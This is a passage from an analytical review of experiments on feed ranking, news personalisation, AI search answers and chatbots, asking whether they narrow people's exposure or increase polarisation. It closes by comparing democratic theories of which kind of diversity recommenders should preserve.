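Replies are one explanation for why ranking selects posts that people say they don't want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each participant completed a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and a language model judged which of these values each post expressed.

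The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a person followed and examined which ones the algorithm was more likely to put in the For You feed. This avoids a weakness of the comparisons by Gauthier's and Morosini's teams, in which the algorithmic feed also included posts from other accounts.

They ranked the 19 values for each person and correlated that order with the order in the feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse, and 0 no relation. The correlation between people's own values and those in their inventory of posts was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between people's own values and those that ranking amplified was −0.15, so ranking tended slightly to amplify values that people said they cared less about. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly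 positive for Republicans in a replication.

Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts to argue with them, and the algorithm then shows them more posts of that kind. The posts that participants liked or reposted mostly matched their values, but the posts that Democrats replied to did not. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

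The evidence for this loop is thin. It comes from 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of recorded engagement consisted of replies, which would be about 65 replies. The study is also observational. In an interview reported by Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein said that the party gap might instead reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts on X. According to the paper, posts that were popular across the platform also fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a feed that favoured popular posts could also produce the gap.

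Some accounts of the study overstate its findings. Stanford HAI, which helped fund the work, reported in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which are much more common than replies, showed the opposite. The study also did not measure anger or political side. A left-wing post demanding that a president obey the law might express respect for rules, a value the algorithm amplified, while a conservative's post about caring for a neighbour might express a value it demoted. A clash of values is therefore only loosely related to cross-cutting exposure.

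The researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes, Stanford HAI reports. Milli and colleagues found a similar effect when they ranked tweets by what people said they wanted.

### Changing the tone of the feed

If tone matters more than the balance of sides, changing the tone should affect how people feel about their opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. Affective polarisation changed by about 2 points on a 100-point thermometer. The Facebook experiments, which had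 changed the sources people saw rather than the hostility of the posts, showed no effect.

A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used an extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for up to six months around the same election. They randomly assigned people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives:

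- One moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added posts from 95 credible news outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

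Averaged over all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. This change is small, but Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. Empathy for the other side, news knowledge and support for political violence didn't change, and people reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell a little on Facebook and Reddit and rose a little on X.

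Only two of the alternatives, moving insults down and adding news, reduced polarisation significantly on their own. Adding news is the nearest to what people usually mean by a more diverse feed. In the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, demoting like-minded sources brought in more of whatever else was in the user's inventory, much of it unrelated to politics, whereas this extension added news from outlets that the researchers had chosen for quality and range. Each alternative had only about 1,400 users, too few to show that these two worked better than the other three.

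In all these experiments, the rest of the platform stayed the same. If a platform moved insults down everyone's feed, people might also write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues expect that this would make the effect larger than they measured. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people among millions cannot test that.

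## Field experiments on news sites, search and audio

The operators of a news site or audio app control its catalogue, so they can keep it fixed while testing a new way of choosing items. They also know what each person would otherwise have seen. Most of the social media experiments lacked at least one of these advantages. For example, switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one also changed which posts could appear.

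However, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025), a review of two decades of published tests on news sites, found that most measured little besides clicks. Clicks can mislead even about engagement. In a Google News test published in 2010, a new system got 30% more clicks on its recommendations, but total clicks on the site didn't increase, so the extra clicks had apparently been diverted from other parts of the page. A few services have also measured the range of what people read or hear.

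### Podcast suggestions at Spotify

In April and May 2019, Spotify ran a two-week experiment on 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast in the app. It showed them a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For one group, a model chose ten podcasts for each person, based mainly on the music they had listened to. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The experiment therefore compared strong personalisation with a weaker form based on demographics.

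Holtz and five co-authors found that people given personalised podcast suggestions on Spotify played 28.9% more podcasts, mostly because more people played at least one. Among those who did, the average entropy of a person's listening across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower. The drop was larger for podcasts played from the home screen, where the effective number of categories fell from 1.92 to 1.71. A measure of how much people's listening differed from their group's average rose by 6%. These results fit the filter bubble theory, which predicts that each person's range will narrow and that people will grow less alike.

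Lee and Hosanagar had found nearly the opposite at a Canadian retailer, where recommendations concentrated overall sales without clearly narrowing what individuals bought. The retailer recommended what other shoppers had viewed or bought, which tends to favour popular products, while Spotify's model used each person's taste. The retailer experiment also compared shoppers who saw recommendations with shoppers who saw none, and measured diversity more by product than by category.

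The evidence that personalisation narrowed listening at Spotify is weaker than the experiment's size suggests. Someone who plays nothing has an entropy of 0, and personalisation led more people to listen, so it raised average entropy across all users. Comparing only listeners avoids this problem but loses the benefit of random assignment, because the personalised group's listeners include people who would otherwise have played nothing. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way and found a similar fall in entropy, but this estimate depends on assumptions about who those people were.

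People who listened only because of the personalised suggestions played about 1.5 podcasts on average, so their entropy also depends heavily on how many category labels each podcast has. Someone who plays a single podcast labelled both "Comedy" and "True Crime" has an effective number of 2, but if it is labelled only "Comedy", the effective number is 1. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer labels.

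Spotify also kept each person's suggestions the same throughout and removed the row once the person had played or followed a podcast, so the experiment could not test a feedback loop.

### An algorithm and an editor in Germany

A large German news site tested personalisation against its editors' ordering for about five months from December 2017 (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021, *The Editor and the Algorithm*). Each time someone opened the homepage, the site randomly showed either the editors' order or a version in which an algorithm filled the fourth position. The algorithm could choose only from the roughly 80 articles that editors had already put on the homepage, and it typically moved one up from ten places further down.

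The researchers compared the same readers' visits with and without the algorithm and found that it raised clicks on the fourth position by about 4%. The editors did better than the algorithm with readers who had visited no more than about three times, and on days with surprising news. For readers with 50 earlier visits, the algorithm got 18.5% more clicks than the editors.

Claussen and colleagues measured the range of people's reading with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration. The index squares each category's percentage share of a person's clicks and adds up the results, so someone who clicks on only one category scores 10,000. The algorithm raised the index by 6%. From the sample's average of about 7,500, that is roughly like going from 85% politics and 15% sport to 88% politics and 12% sport.

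The narrowing was greater for people who already read narrowly, and it increased with the number of visits. One would expect this pattern from a feedback loop, and a two-week experiment would probably have missed it. But frequent visitors may differ from occasional ones in ways that make them respond more strongly to personalisation, so the pattern doesn't show that any one reader's range kept shrinking.

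The effect on what people read overall was probably small, because the 6% applies only to the fourth position, which gets about 3% of the site's clicks. An algorithm that selected every article on the page might have a much larger effect. Some narrowing was also almost inevitable, because the algorithm searched for an article in the reader's favourite category. The index uses broad categories such as politics, sport and finance, so it can't show whether anyone saw fewer political views.

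The researchers have only weak evidence for linking narrowing to extreme political views. They didn't know individual readers' politics, so they used election results from readers' home states. In states where extreme parties did well, the algorithm raised the share of clicks that went to political news. Those readers may not have supported the extreme parties, and a larger share of clicks on political news doesn't mean they read only one side.

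The trial's registration, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019), lists changes in reading across categories among its questions, but it was filed after the trial ended. The abstract of the journal version (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports the results on clicks and doesn't mention how widely people read.

### A little personalisation in Norway

At the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, a small amount of personalisation had the opposite effect on the range of sections. Holzleitner and colleagues, three of whom worked for the newspaper's owner, analysed a 34-day test on about 58,000 subscribers that began at the end of November 2023. Editors placed the first four articles and a few others by hand, and software filled the rest of the page from a pool the editors had chosen.

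The ordinary ranking scored each article from 0 to 100. Popularity made up half the score, while recency and the article's recent click rate made up a quarter each. For the test group, the newspaper added a personal score based on what subscribers with similar histories had read:

new score = 0.8 × ordinary score + 0.2 × personal score

Suppose two articles have ordinary scores of 80 and 68, and personal scores of 20 and 90 for one reader. Their new scores are 68 and 72.4, so the less popular article moves ahead. A personal score cannot make up a gap of more than 25 points in the ordinary score, which keeps the biggest stories near the top for everyone.

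Subscribers with personalised pages clicked about as often as those without, but scrolled past fewer articles to do so. Both the articles they saw and those they clicked were spread more evenly across the newspaper's sections and tended to be less popular. The newspaper later adopted the system.

The German and Norwegian results may differ because personalisation replaced different things and had different amounts of influence. In Norway, a personal score took a fifth of the weight from a formula that mostly promoted what was already popular. In Germany, the algorithm fully controlled one position, where it replaced an editor's choice with an article from the reader's favourite category. This explanation is plausible, but neither test can confirm it because neither varied what personalisation replaced or how much influence it had.

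*Aftenposten*'s sections are no better than the German categories as a guide to viewpoints. The analysis also left out articles that editors placed and articles that nobody clicked, so it doesn't cover the whole page.

### Adding variety to a personalised list

Other publishers have tested ways to make personalised recommendations more varied. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, compared three methods for two weeks on the Dutch site NU.nl, whose editors had worried that personalisation would narrow the topics people saw. The first method took articles from each of the site's six topics in turn, which often put irrelevant topics in the list and still allowed two near-identical articles on the same topic. The other two compared the articles' text and repeatedly removed the article most similar to the rest. One of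 these, which used a language model to represent the text, made the lists more varied and increased clicks.

*Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to balance domestic and world news in a daily newsletter with 120 American readers. For five weeks in 2025, one group's newsletters matched only the mix of topics each person had clicked on before. For the other two groups, the software also tried to match the balance of domestic and world news in that day's Associated Press stories. This increased the variety of news that readers saw and clicked on. For one of these two groups, a language model also rewrote some headlines and summaries to connect them with the reader's interests, with mixed results. Mentioning a related article the person had already read worked better than appealing to a general interest.

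These two tests suggest that a service can add variety without losing readers' interest. Neither included an unpersonalised list, so they can't show whether personalisation had narrowed what readers saw. The newsletter test was also small, with only 40 people in each group.

Findings from one publisher are also hard to generalise to another. The Reuters Institute's *Personalised news* reports that Sky News in Britain doesn't personalise its homepage, while software runs almost all of the homepage at Canada's *The Globe and Mail*, where editors choose the top three stories. None of the tests described here took place at a public broadcaster, where the duty to offer a range of views is usually strongest.

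### AI answers at *The Washington Post*

The most detailed search experiment tested AI answers. From 1 October to 7 November 2024, *The Washington Post* randomly assigned 37,561 readers to one of two versions of its site search. One showed an ordinary list of articles, and the other placed an AI answer, which cited up to five articles, above the same kind of list. Both versions searched the same archive.

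Lee and three co-authors counted each opened article and each displayed answer in the records as one item, divided among 58 topics. For example, an article that is 60% about politics and 40% about economics adds 0.6 to the politics count and 0.4 to the economics count. They called the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group "shared information". These included Israel and Palestine, abortion and immigration, but also cooking and housing.

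The effective number of topics per reader, which is based on this count, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. Readers also consumed 69% more on the widely read topics. The table shows averages per reader.

| | Ordinary search | With AI answers | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items on the 14 widely read topics | 0.68 | 1.14 | +69% |
| Items on the other 44 topics | 0.69 | 1.34 | +95% |
| All items | 1.36 | 2.48 | +82% |
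| Opened articles only | 1.36 | 1.44 | +6% |
| Words in opened articles and displayed answers | 1,710 | 1,953 | +14% |

People's reading could become broader while they also had more in common because common ground is measured here as an amount, while breadth depends on shares. People read more about widely read topics, but their reading about other topics grew faster, so the widely read topics' share of the total fell from about 50% to 46%.

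Suppose one reader sees an item on the election and one on cooking, while another sees one on the election and one on tennis. They share one of their two topics. If the first reader then also sees items on abortion, wildfires and opera, and the second also sees items on abortion, space and chess, they share two of their five topics. The number of shared topics has doubled and each reader sees a wider range, but the shared proportion of each reader's topics has fallen from a half to two-fifths.

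Unlike the market in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the newspaper's audience as a whole also became slightly less concentrated in what it consumed.

### Does a displayed answer count as reading?

Nearly all of the increase comes from counting displayed answers as consumption. Displayed answers account for 98% of the rise on widely read topics. For opened articles alone, the effective number of topics per reader was 4.58 with ordinary search and 4.61 with AI answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the articles people opened shifted slightly towards less popular topics.

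Answers should be counted, but not as equal to articles. The word counts imply that a typical answer had about 100 words and a typical opened article about 1,200, which is why the number of items rose by 82% but the number of words rose by only 14%. Time spent on article and search pages rose by 20%, so people probably read at least some of the answers.

Readers with AI answers also searched 29% more often. Their next action after a search was another search 22% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary search. Some may have become curious about something in the answer. Others may have searched again because the answer didn't help, in which case the count would include both the useless answer and the one that followed it.

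Giving every cited article equal weight in an answer's topics probably adds some breadth. An average of five articles will usually cover more topics than any one of them, even if the answer takes nearly everything from the first and only a minor detail from each of the others. When Lee compared only two randomly chosen items per reader, the effective number was still 3.71 without answers and 4.67 with them, almost the same gap as before. Much of the extra breadth, at least as measured, therefore comes from answers covering more topics per item, and it doesn't depend on people consuming more items.

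The size of the effect depends on the method much more than its direction does. Refitting the topic model reduced the gain from 0.97 topics to 0.32, while estimating topics from the text of the answers instead of the cited articles raised it to 4.22. It seems safe to say that displayed answers covered a wider range of topics than the articles people opened, but the estimate of one extra topic per reader is not reliable.

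The average also covers different kinds of readers in the two groups. Lee calculated individual breadth only for people with at least two items, which included 30% of readers with ordinary search and 61% of those with AI answers. Many in the second group qualified only because answers counted as items. The same problem arose at Spotify, where personalisation changed who became a listener. Adjusting for what readers had done before their first search made little difference, but it can't fully remove the problem.

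The evidence on common ground has a similar weakness. The average overlap between two readers more than tripled with AI answers, but a pair counted as zero if either person had consumed nothing, and far fewer people had consumed nothing with AI answers. Among pairs where both had consumed something, the similarity of their topics rose or fell depending on whether Lee gave each article several topics or only one. AI answers clearly gave more people some information on widely read topics, but it is less clear that they made active readers' interests more alike.

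The newspaper ran the experiment itself and did not disclose the code that assigned readers to groups. The proportion of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, so Lee's main tests compared readers who had first searched on the same day. The two groups had slightly different histories, but the differences were too small to explain the main results. Lee did not register the analysis in advance.

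### Topics, viewpoints and personalisation

Even if the whole increase in breadth is real, it is an increase in the range of topics. Two readers can both get an answer about abortion but see different facts or only one side. An answer can also leave out a disagreement between the articles it cites. Counting topics would not detect this, or a chatbot's tendency to echo its user's view.

The experiment did not test personalisation, although Lee presents the results as countering fears of filter bubbles. Both groups used search, and the difference between them was the AI answer. To test for a filter bubble, the newspaper would have had to compare results or answers tailored to each reader with untailored ones for the same queries. The Spotify, German and Norwegian experiments come closer to this comparison, although they didn't involve search.

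The archive also came from a single publisher, whose editors had already chosen what to cover. A service such as Google's AI Overviews draws on many publishers, so its answers could cover more topics while relying on fewer outlets.

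## Experiments on how people respond to narrower or wider exposure

The case for preserving diversity assumes that what people see affects what they think. The large platform experiments gave mixed results. Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources on Facebook and detected no effect on attitudes, while Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm shifted some opinions. In both experiments, the platform still determined most of what people saw. Other researchers have controlled exposure more directly by building their own recommenders or paying people to follow accounts from the other political side.

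### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, each person watched a starting video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. For half the participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the other half, three did.

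The researchers measured opinions on each policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The smallest effect they could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the experiment. Opinions would shift by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step in the same direction on every five-point question. Nearly all the effects on opinions, trust in the media and affective polarisation were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

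However, the slanted recommendations changed what people watched less than one might expect. They matched the last video, not the viewer, so a liberal who picked a conservative video would next get mostly conservative ones. Someone who started with a liberal video and then chose at random would pick a liberal one 75% of the time at the first choice but only 53% at the fourth. This averages 62% over four choices, compared with 50% for balanced recommendations. In practice, slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded choices by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. That is about a quarter of a video and half a video respectively, or one to two minutes of viewing.

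Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions, which averaged 23 minutes. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, which was often enough to change opinions. But it is fairer to compare that median with the difference in viewing between their two groups, which was a minute or two. By that measure, the experiment is roughly typical.

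The results for the starting videos support this interpretation. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, where the starting video had less influence on later choices, there was no clear difference. This suggests that videos could change opinions if the two groups watched different enough videos.

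The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Researchers showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. YouTube's own recommendations for extreme videos were slightly more moderate than the videos themselves, but the researchers collected those recommendations without any viewing history that YouTube could use to personalise them.

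### Migration news chosen by ideology

A larger change in exposure did have a small effect in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States repeatedly choose one of six articles about migration, with the outlets' names removed. One recommender favoured articles that people who shared the reader's political orientation had rated highly in an earlier survey. A "balanced" one took only half its suggestions from the reader's own group, and a third group of participants got random articles. Left-leaning Americans read an average of 4.5 articles that their own group had liked, out of a possible five, with the first recommender and 1.2 with random articles.

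In both countries, the ideological recommender made opinions on migration slightly more extreme than random articles did. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that this happened only among moderates, but the evidence for this is weak. They tested whether the effect depended on how extreme people were and found nothing significant in either country, so their conclusion rests on the pattern in their graphs. Their headline estimate of 0.17 is for someone with an extremity score of 0, although the scale starts at 1. By the same figures, the effect for someone exactly in the centre is about 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

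The ideological recommender did not change affective polarisation. The balanced recommender reduced it among German moderates, by about 5.5 points out of 100 for someone in the centre. The same statistical model predicts an increase of about 2 points for people at the extremes. The American results were not significant.

A wider range of views may not explain the German result, because most people's reading was no more balanced with the balanced recommender. Left-leaning Germans read on average 2.82 articles that their own group had liked with the balanced recommender, and 2.84 with the ideological one. Only right-leaning readers' choices differed clearly between the two. The counts are based on what a reader's group liked, which may include some articles that argue for the other side.

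### Paying people to follow their opponents

Some psychologists expect opposing views to provoke a backlash, in which people argue against what they read and become more convinced of their original position. The best-known evidence is *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In late 2017 the researchers offered American Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing political side. The researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly surveys that included questions about the posts.

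Republicans invited to follow a liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant. For Republicans who answered every question about the posts correctly, the estimated effect was 0.60 points.

That larger figure doesn't show that closer attention produced a stronger backlash. Such estimates assume that the invitation affected only the people who complied, and roughly divide the average effect by the proportion who did. Only 53 of the 316 invited Republicans (17%) answered everything correctly, so counting only them as compliers would have produced a large estimate whether or not attention mattered.

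Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the backlash. Following the liberal account added political posts to people's feeds, so Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics rather than to seeing liberal views. The account may also have shown them more posts by women and ethnic minorities.

In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (2022), Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak looked for a backlash where they thought it most likely. Over 12 days, they asked liberals to read six political articles from *Breitbart*, *The American Spectator* and *The Blaze*, and conservatives to read six from *Mother Jones*, *Democracy Now* and *The Nation*. About two-thirds of participants fully complied with each task. Browser records showed that people spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each article.

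Participants' opinions did not become more extreme on any of five issues, and they did not feel worse about the opposing party. They became slightly more hostile to people who disagreed with them on particular issues, such as immigration, but these effects disappeared after correction for the number of tests. Those who complied most fully became more moderate on gun control.

The readers' comments help explain the lack of a backlash. For five of the six outlets, more than half of the comments were neutral or positive, and fewer than 10% used uncivil language. One Democrat reported "a new grain of respect for Trump" after reading an article by the conservative writer Ben Stein. But participants could choose their articles, and may have avoided those that would have annoyed them most.

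### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a much larger change in the news people watched. As they explained to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks before the 2020 US election. Participants watched a median of seven hours a week and had to pass quizzes on the programmes to be paid. On average, they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the experiment included about 800 people, 92% of them Republicans, with more than 300 in the paid group.

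Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that these viewers were 6 percentage points more likely than the unpaid group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer. Their votes and party loyalties didn't change, nor did their attitudes on race, climate change and policing.

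Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes partly to what they call "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network leaves out news that hurts its own side. Fox gave less time to Trump's failures in the pandemic, and CNN gave less to the agreements he had helped arrange between Israel and Arab states. People who had watched CNN were more likely to doubt that Fox would report something bad about Trump, but their opinion of CNN stayed the same.

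Watching CNN also reduced the time participants spent on Fox, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing the other side from that of hearing less of their own. Someone who replaced Fox with CNN entirely would have switched from one filtered selection to another, not necessarily to a wider range of views. To measure the effect of breadth, researchers would need a third group that added CNN without watching less Fox.

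### Why the results differ

The amount of exposure varied widely between experiments. Bail's automated accounts reposted about 720 messages in a month, Casas and colleagues' participants read for roughly 16 minutes, and the CNN viewers watched for about 28 hours. The CNN viewers had the most exposure but moved towards the other side, which suggests that backlash does not simply grow with the amount of exposure.

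The source of the messages is a more promising explanation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with Levy's Facebook experiment, in which opposing news slightly reduced affective polarisation. Levy used news outlets, whereas Bail and colleagues used a mix that included politicians and commentators. People can learn something new from a news report, while a politician's post may mainly remind them which party they dislike. Tone could matter for the same reason. But none of these experiments varied source or tone alone, so they can't show how much either contributed.

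The researchers also measured different outcomes. Beliefs about recent events are easier to change than general ideology, especially if a television channel covers those events every evening. Bail and colleagues measured positions on long-standing policy questions, and CNN viewers' attitudes on race and climate change didn't change either.

Finally, the two experiments recruited different kinds of people. Everyone in the CNN experiment had agreed to watch the channel for money, which probably excluded the people who hated it most. Bail's participants used Twitter at least three times a week and identified with a party. People who rarely follow politics might react to both treatments differently from these participants.

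Together, these experiments suggest that backlash is possible but uncommon. Casas and colleagues also cite three experiments in which Guess and Coppock looked for backlash on contentious issues and did not find it.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

The way people phrase their questions to a chatbot influences which views they see. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. In a second experiment, they added chatbots that took the user's side or the opposite side.

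One-sided querying was measured as the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their own view minus the percentage that favoured the opposing view. The short essay each person wrote afterwards was scored the same way, using sentences instead of queries.

| | Web search | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the user's side | Chatbot on the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean of queries towards the user's view | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
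| Lean of essays towards the user's view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards a stronger opinion, on a six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

People asked the neutral chatbot more one-sided questions than they asked the search engine, but each person made only three or four queries, so the difference is about half a query per person. Search users could also be selective in which results they opened. They opened an average of 4.48 articles on their own side and 3.28 on the other. Calculated in the same way and leaving out neutral articles, that is a lean of about 15%, almost the same as in questions to the neutral chatbot. Chatbot users may therefore have shown in their questions some of the selectivity that search users showed in their clicks, without being much more selective overall.

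One result suggests that using the neutral chatbot also affected how people responded to new articles. After the task, all participants rated their agreement with two new articles, one on each side. The gap between the two ratings was 1.84 points on a five-point scale for users of the neutral chatbot and 0.80 for search users. However, neither group's opinion on the topic changed, and their essays were equally one-sided.

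The chatbot that took the user's side had a much clearer effect on queries, though its effect on opinions narrowly missed statistical significance. Users rated it only slightly more biased towards them than the neutral chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they noticed when a chatbot opposed them. The opposing chatbot made essays more balanced without making queries significantly less one-sided, so people can apparently take in the other side's arguments without looking for them.

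Later work supports the idea that chat depends heavily on what users already have in mind. In an experiment on finding live events, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found that people using only a chatbot searched for longer and were less satisfied than people using conventional filters. Filters show users what is available, whereas chat users have to guess, and their guesses shape the results. Offering chat alongside filters removed nearly all the disadvantage. The experiment didn't involve political views, but a list of the main positions in a debate could similarly help users of a political chatbot.

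Other recent experiments use chatbots to widen exposure. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots with 1,983 participants and found that polarisation fell when a chatbot defied what people expected of its party. This fits the idea that the source of an argument matters as well as its content. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had people talk to a chatbot before a discussion with other people. It suggests that an opposing chatbot may lead users to question their assumptions, while an agreeable one may encourage them to use more affirming language with each other. If so, a chatbot that agrees with its users could narrow the arguments they hear and still make their conversations friendlier.

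### Weeks of exposure and years of use

A short experiment can't show whether small effects build up or fade. Suppose a slanted feed moves opinions by 0.01 a month on Liu's scale, too little for those experiments to detect reliably. If none of the shift fades, it reaches 0.6 after five years, more than half the scale. If half of the total fades every month, it never exceeds 0.02. The CNN experiment suggests that effects fade. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that most viewers had gone back to Fox and that many of the effects seemed to have disappeared, though the later data were inconclusive.

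Effects can also appear late. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people argued against their own position while an AI argued for it. The paper suggests that the AI's arguments held back a change of opinion at first, but that people forgot them sooner than the arguments they had made themselves. A survey taken immediately afterwards would have missed the change.

Payment creates a different problem, because it gets people to watch or read things they would normally skip. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives". His experiment shows what can happen when such people do watch, but a recommender that only offers them CNN may have no effect. The quizzes probably also made participants remember more than ordinary viewers would.

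People in these experiments also knew that researchers were studying them, and many could see that their news had changed. Someone paid to switch from Fox to CNN, for example, can compare the two and see what each leaves out. A personalised feed changes gradually, so its users may never notice that it has dropped one side, and they have nothing to compare it with.

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That is reasonable for the claim that YouTube quickly radicalises most of its viewers, but their experiments are much weaker evidence about slow effects or small groups. For ethical reasons, they also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which feature heavily in fears about radicalisation. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in a hundred by half the scale and left everyone else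 unchanged, the average would shift by only 0.005 of the scale, far too little for these experiments to detect. One in a hundred of YouTube's roughly two billion monthly users is about 20 million people.

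## Which diversity a recommender or search engine should preserve

Evidence about effects can't settle which kind of diversity a recommender should preserve, because supporters of democracy disagree about which effects are good. If a feed made people surer of their political views and more likely to vote, some would welcome that and others would worry about it. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, traces the disagreement to theories of democracy that differ over what citizens need from the news.

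### Four ideals and their premises

Liberals hold that people are the best judges of what they need to know, and that democracy requires little of most citizens beyond an informed vote. If both are right, a recommender should mostly follow each person's own choices, even if they choose entertainment such as cat videos. Helberger attaches some conditions. The news service should still alert everyone to crises and cover the main issues before an election. Users should have some control over the recommender, and nobody should use it to manipulate them. The service should not deliberately exclude any opinion, though it need not give unpopular ones a prominent place.

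From this standpoint, some narrow feeds are valuable. Someone who reads about little except water policy may become one of the experts other citizens rely on, so Helberger suggests that a filter bubble can be an "expertise bubble". But the liberal argument defends what people choose, and the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues suggested that engagement is imperfect evidence of that. The argument therefore supports ranking by engagement less than it might seem to.

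Participatory democrats think that people govern themselves only if everyone can take part in politics, so they want the news to equip people to act, whether or not those people would have chosen to read it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that people should see the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles. A recommender might show a 19-year-old a short explainer on a migration bill and a retired judge a legal analysis of it. Helberger's participatory recommender represents the main viewpoints in proportion to their place in society, as reflective diversity requires, and can use emotional or rousing styles. But she also says this tradition values equality over proportionality, so its supporters may disagree about how much space each viewpoint should get.

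Deliberative democrats believe that people work out their political preferences through discussion, by comparing reasons, including reasons against their own position. This requires a common agenda, equal room for competing positions (open diversity) and a calm, impartial tone. Personalisation can help here, because a recommender that tracks which arguments a person has read can offer ones they haven't. But it first has to infer the person's politics, which liberals would consider a loss of privacy.

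Critical theorists doubt that calm discussion treats everyone equally. Powerful and educated people know how to sound reasonable, so requiring civility can exclude the people with the most to complain about. A critical recommender would give extra room to marginalised people, including when they are angry or provocative. Some filter bubbles could also help members of a minority find each other and gain the confidence to speak out. Helberger thinks a critical recommender is unlikely to develop under normal market conditions, but that public broadcasters and civil rights groups might find it useful.

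*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that writers on recommenders have wrongly neglected agonism, a tradition that treats political conflict as a permanent part of democracy.

### The same story under each ideal

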